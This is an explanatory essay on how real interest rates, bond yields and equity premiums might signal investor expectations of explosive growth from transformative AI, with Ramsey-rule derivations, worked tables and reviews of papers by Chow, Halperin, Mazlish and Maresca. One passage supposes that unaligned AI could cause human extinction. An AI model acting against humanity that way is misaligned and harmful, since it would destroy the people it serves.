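# How markets and long-term portfolios might respond to rapid economic growth from transformative AI

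## What is AI-driven rapid growth, and which market prices would show it?

AI-driven rapid growth means economies expanding much faster than they have in modern times because artificial intelligence takes over work that people now do. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Some economists and many people at AI companies think AI could raise that rate to 10%, 30% or more. Other economists expect an effect so small that it would be hard to detect in national statistics. Which view is right matters to anyone who saves, lends or owns shares, because today's bond and share prices depend on what buyers think the economy will be like in ten or thirty years. Those prices are therefore evidence of what investors expect.

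### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined it by its effects rather than its abilities, so a system that falls well short of a human mind would qualify if its consequences were large enough. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead require machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report for Open Philanthropy, required AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year.

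Explosive growth is the narrower idea, which Davidson (2021) defines in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster halved world output and a recovery then raised it by 40%, output would be only 70% of its old peak, so the rebound would not count.

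Growth can be transformative without being explosive. An economy that grows by 6% a year, far below an explosive rate, ends up about eighteen times as large after fifty years, which is a transformation by most standards.

### Why automation might speed growth, and what might stop it

Production today needs both machines and workers. A bakery that doubles its ovens but not its bakers gets less than twice the bread, and each further oven adds less. Savings can buy more ovens but not more people. Growiec and Prettner explain that full automation would change this, because an economy can build more of the computers and robots that do the workers' jobs. Suppose each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the owners reinvest 30% of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 15% minus 5%, or 10% a year, without any new inventions. If each dollar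 of machines produced a dollar of output, the rate would be 25%. Growiec and Prettner expect growth to rise towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. Automated research could add a second loop, in which output funds more AI researchers and their ideas raise output again. Davidson sees a precedent in the past 10,000 years, when growth sped up because higher output supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families stopped having more children, but AI workers would restore it because an economy with higher output could build more of them.

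The main reason for doubt is that tasks depend on each other. Drafting building plans faster does little for housing if the number of electricians stays the same. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5; any value below 1 means that a shortage of one task holds back the rest. With that value, suppose AI made tasks worth 30% of all spending free, and workers moved to the remaining tasks. Output would rise to 1/0.7², or about twice its old level, and then stop rising, because people would still have to do the other 70%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 7 percentage points a year to growth. Research is limited in the same way, since many experiments need physical work and laboratories: even in the paper's most extreme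 scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) name five conditions that must all hold for growth to explode soon. First, automation must spread fast through the whole economy. Second, people must keep spending heavily on what the machines make, instead of shifting their money to things that stay scarce. Third, someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. Fourth, AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value. Fifth, AI must automate research well enough for technology itself to improve explosively.

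How tight these bottlenecks would be is an empirical question, and nobody has yet observed an economy growing rapidly because of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu, who reviewed a dozen arguments on both sides, complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would still allow. Their complaint is reasonable, because an electricity shortage that begins only after output has grown tenfold does not prevent the tenfold growth. Growiec and Prettner, on the other side, simply assume enough energy and hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI, which built a model of AI and growth called GATE, write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that explosive growth now seems possible to them in a wider range of scenarios than before. They concede that no single model captures every bottleneck, but add that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks modest may be choosing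 the answer in advance. Korinek and colleagues say the small research effect in their model is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

### The range of forecasts

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's economic effect is at the low end. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put it at about 0.7 percentage points of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. They themselves infer far larger effects from AI firms' spending. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives Acemoglu's range for the effect on GDP as 0.93–1.56% over the decade, depending on investment, compared with a Goldman Sachs figure of 7%.

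Acemoglu's estimate multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the saving on each task and by labour's share of costs. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's estimate, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a higher figure still from a similar calculation. It multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%, which gives about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. The 175.1% gain is extrapolated from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to models that did not yet exist, so the result depends on that trend holding. Still, the comparison shows that the formula can give high estimates as well as low ones.

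Several estimates fall in the middle of the range. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the United States, in which growth in 2030 is 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%, against 2% without AI, but they don't assign probabilities to them. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the plain-language companion to their paper, the mildest scenario has roughly the impact of the internet. Their model covers only cognitive work. It omits advances in robotics, which could make growth faster, and financial disruption and slumps in demand, which could make it slower. Moll and Imas regard 4–5% growth as a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Simulations by RAND, a research organisation, compare AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them completely. Full replacement adds 3.8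 percentage points to annual growth on average (2.6 at the median), and RAND presents the results as an upper bound.

Forecasts from inside the AI industry are higher. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as forecasting growth of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as forecasting 30% or more. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before the end of the century, though they warn against putting much confidence in that estimate. Both pairs could be right, since Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

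Small differences in these rates compound into enormous differences in wealth:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years | Whose figure is close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | US without AI, Korinek and colleagues |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 times | 4.3 times | Baseline of Moll and Imas |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times | 17 times | Low end of Amodei's range |
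| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | 2,600 times | Threshold for explosive growth |

For this reason Moll and Imas advise people to first ask how much richer the world will be in fifteen years, and then work out the growth rate. An answer of "twice as rich", which already sounds bold, implies growth of 4.7% a year.

### A capability date is not a growth date

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did at the start of 2026. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nine days later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), on the news site Defense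 One, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may come as soon as 2027.

None of these is a forecast of when growth will speed up, because firms must first adopt a new capability, reorganise around it and build the equipment to run it. That process is at an early stage. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity growth looks small so far.

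In a large survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people what they expected overall, and what they would expect if AI surpassed humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the sample included 69 economists and 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast for US growth was 2.5%. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the economists expected only 3.5% by 2050. The survey also found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would exist.

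The survey's conditional answers call for caution because the economists were judging a situation without precedent, and their answers varied widely once they had to imagine it. The survey is also older than the November forecasts, but these answers do not depend on when capable AI arrives, so earlier arrival dates alone are no reason to discard them.

### Bonds, shares and what their prices reveal

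A bond is a promise of fixed future payments, and its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end. Price and yield move in opposite directions. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $82 at a yield of 2% and $61 at a yield of 5%. If the payment is thirty years away, the same change in yield cuts the price from $55 to $23. Economists call converting a future sum to its value today "discounting," and they apply it to every asset. At 5%, for example, $1,000 of rent due in twenty years is worth $377 now.

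A real interest rate measures the growth in what an investor's money can buy, so it is roughly the nominal (dollar) rate minus expected inflation. If a bond yields 4.5% and investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the real rate is about 2%. Economists can't observe expected inflation directly, so they look at Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. After a year of 3% inflation, the Treasury raises the principal of a $1,000 bond to $1,030 and pays interest on the larger sum. Because this adjustment protects the buyer against inflation, the yield on TIPS is itself a real rate.

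Long-term yields also contain a term premium, the extra return that lenders want for tying up their money for years at a fixed rate. If investors expect short-term rates to average 3% over the next decade and a ten-year bond yields 3.6%, the term premium is 0.6 points. A rise in long-term yields can therefore mean that investors expect a change in the economy that will raise short-term rates, or only that they want a larger term premium. Economists estimate the natural rate of interest, or r*, which is the short-term real rate they expect once temporary shocks are over. If a recession has pushed the short-term real rate down to –1% and they expect it to settle at 1%, their estimate of r* is 1%.

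Investors also want compensation for holding shares because the payments aren't fixed. The equity premium is the extra return they expect from shares over safe bonds. If they expect 2% from bonds and 6% from shares, the premium is 4 percentage points. At that 6% return, a share that will pay a $4 dividend next year, with dividends growing by 2% a year forever, is worth $4/(0.06 – 0.02), or $100. If expected growth and the required return both rise by one percentage point, the share is still worth $100, so faster growth doesn't necessarily change share prices.

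The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market by trading on it. If everyone could see that a share selling for $80 would be worth $100 in a year, and similar investments returned 5%, buyers would immediately bid it up to about $95. The hypothesis does not require markets to foresee the future. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if AI takes off and $100 if it does not. Ignoring risk and discounting, it should sell for $110 if the best available estimate of the chance of a take-off is 10%, and that price was not a mistake even if the take-off then happens. A 1% chance of $1,100 and a 99% chance of $100 would also give a price of $110. Because a price averages over possible outcomes, inferring the probability of any one outcome from it requires further assumptions.

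Economists working on this question watch the long-term real interest rate most closely of all these prices. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders become harder to find and the rate should rise. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, called the rate a gut check in the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). When he spoke, on 31 March 2026, the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He thought that an expectation of 30% growth, or even 10%, would be hard to miss in the rate, but that an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect. If he is right, interest rates are a better test of extreme growth forecasts than of moderate ones, which include most economists' predictions.

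What do bond and share prices suggest investors expect from AI? How could a long-term investor respond, particularly one who thinks those expectations are wrong?

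## Why would expected growth or extinction push up real interest rates?

The prospect of growth should raise real interest rates because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. The prospect of extinction should also raise them, since people who expect to die have even less reason to save. Economists combine the two effects in the Ramsey rule, a formula derived from one person's choice between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year.

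### From one person's choice to the Ramsey rule

An extra dollar is worth less to a person who already spends a lot. Economists usually assume its value is proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is yearly spending and γ is risk aversion. Doubling someone's spending halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

Suppose this person lends one dollar for a year at a real rate r and gets back 1 + r dollars. Impatience divides the value of next year's spending by 1 + ρ. With probability δ humanity dies out during the year and nobody can spend the money, so only a share 1 – δ of its value counts. If the person's spending also grows at a rate g, the value of each extra dollar falls by a factor of (1 + g)^γ. Lending the dollar is exactly as good as spending it when

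(1 + r)(1 – δ) / [(1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ] = 1

Solving for the interest rate gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 – δ). For small rates this is very nearly

r = ρ + δ + γg

and the short formula is exact if all the rates compound continuously.

A person who finds the market rate higher than this can lend more, but the economy as a whole can't, because every loan needs a borrower. If total output is given, the rate has to move until people are content to spend what the economy produces. This is why a formula for one person's choice can also be used to predict the market rate.

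With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% adds about one percentage point to either rate. Adding the risk this way is an approximation that fails for large risks, which require the exact formula. For example, ignoring impatience and growth, if humanity had a 50% chance of going extinct next year, someone who borrowed $10 at 0% would repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody would be left to collect. The expected repayment equals the $10 borrowed only at an interest rate of 100%, which is the rate the exact formula gives.

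Expected extinction pushes up real interest rates because people have less reason to save if no one will be left to enjoy the savings. Fear of a disaster that people survive, such as a severe depression, lowers rates. A safe bond pays the survivors when they are poor and need the money most, so people save more.

The Ramsey rule describes people's willingness to save, but firms' demand for their savings matters too. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that borrowing to build data centres, such as Meta's bond of about $27 billion, was probably raising rates already. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, quote the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr as saying that AI would make firms want to invest more and that households expecting higher wages would save less. Barr had modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate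 because of higher productivity.

### Uncertainty lowers the rate

So far the person has known next year's growth in advance. Suppose instead that someone with γ = 1, who was sure of spending $40,000 next year, now has equal chances of spending $20,000 or $60,000. Their average spending is the same, but an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them at $20,000 as at $40,000, and two-thirds as much at $60,000. On average, it is worth 1.33 times as much as before. Savings are therefore more valuable, so the person will accept a lower interest rate. Economists call the extra saving that uncertainty encourages precautionary saving.

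If growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if the logarithm of spending does), the rule gains one term:

r = ρ + δ + γg – ½γ²σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, which measures how widely growth might vary. In normal times the uncertainty term is small. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it lowers the rate by only 0.08 points. AI could make the term large enough to matter. If news about AI raised expected growth from 2% to 3% but also raised the standard deviation from 2 points to 12, the growth term would add 2 points to the rate and the uncertainty term would subtract 2.8. The rate would then fall by 0.8 points, even though people expected to be richer on average.

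The basic link between growth and real interest rates holds in several more complicated models, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) review in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. For example, when people can't insure against losing a job, they save more and the rate is lower at every level of growth, but in the standard version of that model an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by the same amount as in the basic model. The link also holds when young and old generations trade with each other. It can fail if growth does not reduce the value of an extra dollar, perhaps because new products keep giving people reasons to spend, or because people care only about how they compare with their neighbours. In some models, faster growth comes with lower rates.

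### The argument from low interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the Ramsey rule to ask whether investors expected transformative AI. Their essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with two outcomes that people in AI research take seriously. Advanced AI might cause explosive growth if it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, or it might kill everyone if it is unaligned. Growth raises g and extinction risk raises δ, so either prospect should push up long-term real rates. Interest rates are therefore easier to interpret than share prices, which growth might raise but extinction would make worthless.

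Yet real rates were low. The US thirty-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of –2.4%. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either investors were right and transformative AI was probably decades away, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Researchers estimated how high rates should have been using a model with a yearly chance of transformative AI, based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. Its arrival had an 85% chance of raising growth from 1.8% to 30% and a 15% chance of causing human extinction. With impatience set at 1% and risk aversion at 1, the model's thirty-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if AI never arrived. Shorter timelines had much larger effects. A 50% chance of arrival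 by 2032, with the same yearly chance afterwards, raised the rate by 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 raised it by 13. Real rates in the researchers' data had never gone above 5%, so they wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years.

Chow and his co-authors base their case for trusting the market partly on its record. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the stock market seems to have identified the responsible contractor before investigators had published anything definitive. After the first hydrogen bomb tests were announced in 1954, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461%, while share prices for producers of other radioactive metals, as the essay calls them, did not change. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from this that the bombs contained lithium. But both cases concern facts that some people already knew, which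 is different from forecasting a technology thirty years ahead. Chow and his co-authors list tests of long-range market forecasts among the research still to do.

A third possibility is that investors expect a great deal from AI but don't push up rates, because the Ramsey rule poorly predicts their behavior. As the essay itself notes, comparing a price with its "correct" value tests the market and the formula for that value at the same time. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Whether low rates imply long timelines therefore depends on how closely growth and real rates have moved together in the past.

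### What the data show about growth and rates

The first difficulty is measuring the real rate. Most earlier studies took the yield on an ordinary bond and subtracted a forecast of inflation based on past inflation. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when inflation is changing fast. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, and a simple statistical forecast would have projected about the same for the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%, and using their forecast instead would raise the estimated real rate by about one percentage point.

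Chow and colleagues avoided the problem by using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are already real rates. The bonds came from the United States (since 1999), Britain (since 1985), Australia (since 1995) and Canada (since 1991). For each country, they plotted the yield on the last trading day of each year against average GDP growth over the following ten years. For the United States and Britain, they also did this over fifteen and twenty years. Faster growth followed higher real rates at all three horizons. The fitted line predicted US growth of 2.6% a year over the decade after 2022 and British growth of 0.7%, though they warn that this prediction takes the data "far too seriously".

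The charts contain much less information than the number of points suggests. The US data give 14 points at the ten-year horizon, one for each year from 1999 to 2012, but they cover only 23 years of growth, enough for just two non-overlapping decades. At the twenty-year horizon there are four US points, and even the first and last share 17 of their 20 years. The countries aren't independent either, because their growth rates tend to rise and fall together.

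Other slow changes could produce the same pattern. Christensen and Rudebusch list several explanations economists give for the natural rate's long fall before 2020, including slower productivity growth, ageing populations, cheaper machinery and heavy saving in emerging economies. An ageing population can both slow growth and increase saving, so growth and interest rates would fall together even if expectations about growth had no effect on rates. The charts are evidence against the claim that growth and interest rates are unrelated, but we can't use them to estimate how much rates would rise if investors came to expect growth to accelerate.

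The second set of evidence uses direct measures of expectations: ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation in 89 countries. Consensus Economics collected these from professional forecasters, twice a year before 2014 and quarterly since. To estimate real rates, Chow and colleagues subtracted expected inflation and an estimate of government default risk from ten-year bond yields. They mainly tested whether a country's real rate rose when forecasters raised their growth forecasts. Comparing each country with itself over time removes any permanent differences between countries. They also ran the same tests on inflation-linked bonds in the smaller group of countries that issue them.

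A one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in the real rate of between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53, across changes measured from one survey to the next, over two years and over five years. Under the Ramsey rule, this ratio is an estimate of γ. All twelve estimates were positive, and eleven were significant at the 5% level. But changes in expected growth accounted for only 1–10% of the variation in real-rate changes.

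These regressions are better evidence than the charts, but they still don't isolate cause and effect. For example, a government that announces a large building programme might raise both growth forecasts and its own borrowing costs. At short horizons, interest rates can also affect growth, because a central bank slows the economy when it raises rates. This is one reason to use ten-year forecasts. Chow and colleagues also dropped cases in which the growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, to keep out noisy data. They report that the signs stayed the same when those cases were included, but a jump from 2% to 30% growth would be 56 times the largest change allowed in the main sample.

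Patents could provide a cleaner test. A valuable new patent gives investors a reason to expect faster growth, and if its timing is unrelated to interest rates, a later rise in rates probably comes from the change in expectations. Chow and colleagues planned to use patent shocks already measured by other economists. In their November 2023 introduction, they described the link as confirmed, but the section on patents contains no estimates, only a one-sentence summary and the words "In progress". In the abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they still wrote that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher real rates.

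*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) describes the findings of the June 2026 version more cautiously, as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. It also cites five earlier studies that found a modest or even negative relationship. Those studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both, so differences in measurement may explain the conflict. On balance, the evidence supports a positive link at long horizons, but its size is uncertain, and nobody has observed it when growth changes by more than a few percentage points.

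### Do people save less when they expect to die?

There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects real interest rates, because no one has a reliable record of how that risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues instead use studies of people who learned new information about their own life expectancy.

In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached some places before others. Where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment there, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about their own survival. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953,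 and each extra year of life expectancy brought a 3% increase in years of schooling.

All four results fit the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see. Two of them, however, concern schooling, which pays off over a working life and is a very different investment from government bonds. None measures an interest rate. One person saving less hardly changes the market rate, so the effect of a whole economy saving less has to be inferred from theory. People facing their own death may save for their children, a motive that extinction would remove, so extinction risk could reduce saving more than these studies suggest.

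The Cold War is the closest example of a shared risk, but the research on it is thin, and Chow and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In their essay, they write that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. In the 2023 paper, they link a higher perceived risk to a higher savings rate, then cite a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s that found the opposite. Nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, who could use any savings they still had.

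### How much would a 20% chance of explosive growth raise the yield?

Investors are never certain that growth will accelerate. To see how a chance of acceleration affects today's yield, suppose a bond pays $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. Impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1, and there is no extinction risk. Growth is 2% for the first fifteen years, then either stays at 2% or jumps to 30%, and nobody learns which before year 15. All rates compound continuously.

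If growth never jumps, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 3% in every year, and the bond is worth $407 today. If the jump is certain, the rate is 3% for fifteen years and 31% for the next fifteen, which averages 17%. The bond is then worth $6, because by year 30 people would be spending about 120 times as much as they do now and an extra $1,000 would mean little to them.

A 20% chance of the jump makes the bond worth 80% of $407 plus 20% of $6, or $326. A bond that costs $326 and pays $1,000 in thirty years yields 3.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and compares each result with a simple average of the 3% and 17% yields.

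| Chance of the jump | Bond price today | Actual yield | Average of the two yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $407 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | $367 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| 20% | $326 | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| 50% | $206 | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| 90% | $46 | 10.3% | 15.6% |
| 100% | $6 | 17.0% | 17.0% |

The last column is wrong because a buyer pays a single price for the bond before knowing which future will happen. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the price of a safe bond is the average of what its payment is worth in each possible future, and the yield is then calculated from that price. Most of the $326 comes from the future in which growth stays slow and $1,000 is still valuable to the buyer, so the yield stays close to that future's 3%.

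This also explains why the speed of growth after the jump hardly matters. If fast growth has a 20% chance, it can at most reduce the bond's value in that outcome from $6 to nothing, which would lower today's price by about a dollar. Extinction in year 15 would also reduce that value to nothing, and the yield would again be 3.7%. For the same reason, in the essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, raising the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% moved the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

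If a bond would be nearly worthless in the AI outcome, its yield rises by roughly –ln(1 – p)/T, where p is the chance of that outcome and T is the bond's life in years. For a thirty-year bond and a 20% chance, the rise is 0.74 percentage points. If the jump is certain, lowering γ from 1 to 0.53, the average estimate from the 89-country data, reduces the yield from 17% to about 9.5%. With a 20% chance of the jump, the same change in γ only reduces the rise in yield from 0.73 points to 0.66.

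The larger effects in the essay come from much higher probabilities. Cotra's yearly probabilities imply about a 63% chance over thirty years. The shortcut turns that into a rise of 3.3 percentage points, close to the model's 3.1. A 50% chance by 2032 becomes almost 88% over the life of the bond if the yearly rate stays the same. If the Ramsey rule holds, low rates in 2022 were therefore strong evidence against investors thinking transformative AI was nearly certain within thirty years, but much weaker evidence against them giving it a 10% or 20% chance.

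Comparing bonds of different lengths helps somewhat. In the example, a fifteen-year bond yields 3% whatever happens later, so all of the effect falls on the second fifteen years. At a 20% chance of explosive growth, the implied rate for those years alone rises from 3% to about 4.5%, an increase twice as large as that in the thirty-year yield. An observer still has to know what the rate would have been without AI. The essay's model put the thirty-year rate without AI at 2.8% when the actual rate was 1.6%. That 1.2-point error is as large as the effect of a 30% chance of explosive growth.

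## Could growth take off while interest rates stay low?

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person, whose spending rises when output rises. In a real economy, some people could become poorer while total output soared. If AI raises output by replacing workers, those workers have more reason to save, and their savings could hold interest rates down.

### Workers who can buy only bonds

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, developed this idea in a 2026 model with many households that own unequal amounts of capital. In the baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe rate falls to near zero. Under the Ramsey rule with risk aversion of 1, the same rise in growth would raise the rate by nine percentage points. The equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields on longer bonds also fall, but only slightly, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. Marginal Revolution's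 *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reproduces the paper's abstract.

The extra demand for bonds comes from households that live on wages and can't invest in shares or other risky capital. They expect to lose their wages to AI, and safe bonds are their only way to save for that. Maresca, quoted in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* (2026), writes that they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Their buying pushes bond prices up and yields down.

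The natural sellers of bonds are the owners of capital, who expect to be rich. A much simpler economy than Maresca's shows why they don't borrow enough to push the rate back up. Out of every $100 of income, workers earn $60 and owners receive $40. AI has a 50% chance of arriving next year. If it doesn't arrive, everyone's income rises by 2%. If it does, total income rises by 11%, but workers' income halves and owners' income roughly doubles. Risk aversion is 1 and impatience is 1%. The two groups can lend to each other without limit, but workers can't buy capital.

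| | Today | Next year without AI | Next year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | $60.0 | $61.2 | $30.0 |
| Workers' spending | $51.8 | $69.0 | $37.8 |
| Owners' income | $40.0 | $40.8 | $81.0 |
| Owners' spending | $48.2 | $33.0 | $73.2 |

Workers pay $8.2 for bonds that repay $7.8, a real return of about –4.7%. They accept the loss because an extra dollar would be worth so much to them if their wages halved. Owners don't borrow more, even at a negative rate, because they must repay the debt whether or not AI arrives. If it doesn't, they have only $33 left to spend.

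If both groups could trade capital as well as bonds, without limit, they would share the risk completely. Everyone's spending would rise and fall with total income, and the safe rate would be 7.4%. The expected return on capital is 8.9% in both versions, so barring workers from buying capital raises the equity premium from 1.5 percentage points to almost 14. In this example, unequal ownership lowers the safe rate only if workers also can't buy capital, which would protect them.

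That assumption is too strong for a country where many workers own shares through pension funds. If workers in the example already owned a quarter of the capital, the safe rate would be about 0.2%, well above –4.7% but still below the 3% it would be if AI had no chance of arriving. A government could weaken the effect further by taxing owners' gains and paying the money to workers.

Maresca concludes that economists should be cautious about treating long-term yields as a signal of whether markets expect transformative AI. His model weakens the argument that low rates imply long timelines, but it also makes predictions that economists can check. If people expected transformative AI, wage earners who thought it would replace them would be saving more, and investors would be demanding far higher returns on shares than on bonds.

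### A race to own capital

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the paper's model, all households start with the same wealth and can buy capital. When AI arrives, it replaces every human worker, and their wages go to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of this income depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. In the baseline, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more of the AI income. Bonds don't count towards the share.

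A dollar of capital therefore earns its ordinary return plus a chance of future AI income. Suppose capital earns 2% a year, AI has a 5% chance of arriving next year, and each dollar of capital would then bring AI income worth $2. The expected return on capital is 2% plus 10%, or 12%, and investors who were indifferent to risk wouldn't hold a bond that paid less. Maresca calls the extra return the strategic premium.

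He calculated the resulting interest rates under two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive. One follows Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the other follows Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose users put more weight on the next few years. He assumed growth of 1.8% before AI and 30% afterwards.

| How AI income depends on wealth | One-year rate (Cotra) | Thirty-year rate (Cotra) | One-year rate (Metaculus) | Thirty-year rate (Metaculus) |
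|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| In proportion to wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| In proportion to wealth squared | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |

The first row is close to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's model without extinction risk. Most of the increase comes from letting wealth matter at all, while making it matter more adds little.

Households in this model save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. None gains an advantage over the others, because they all save the same amount and their shares of AI income stay the same. Since the households are identical, the 10% and 16% rates are those at which nobody wants to borrow to buy more capital, and no one actually lends at them.

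The race also depends on a fixed supply of AI labour. If savings could fund more AI workers, as they fund more machines, a household that missed the start could buy a share later. Higher saving might then be useful because it would fund the data centres that bring AI's benefits sooner. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, a forum post about the paper, Maresca replied that both mechanisms are probably at work and that he had chosen to study the race.

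In both of Maresca's models, people save more because they fear losing their wages to AI. Bonds must pay more when every household can buy capital instead, whereas workers who can buy only bonds will accept almost any return. The Breakdown reports that Maresca thinks the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Real economies contain both kinds of household, so theory alone can't settle even whether interest rates would rise or fall. That depends on how many people are shut out of owning capital, how much they save, and how much the owners are willing to borrow.

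### Precautionary saving against job loss

Even if every household owns the same assets, rates can fall if nobody knows whose job AI will take. Suppose average spending grows by 5% next year, with risk aversion of 1 and impatience of 1%. If everyone's spending grows equally, the safe rate is 6.1%. Now suppose AI makes a random 5% of people cut their spending by 60%, while the other 95% spend 8.4% more. Average growth is still 5%, but if people can't insure against that loss, the rate falls to 0.9%. Without AI, with 2% growth and no job risk, the rate would have been 3%.

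Faster growth alone would raise the interest rate, but the job risk that comes with it outweighs that effect. This result depends on the assumption that people can't insure against that risk. If the winners fully compensated the losers, the rate would return to 6.1%.

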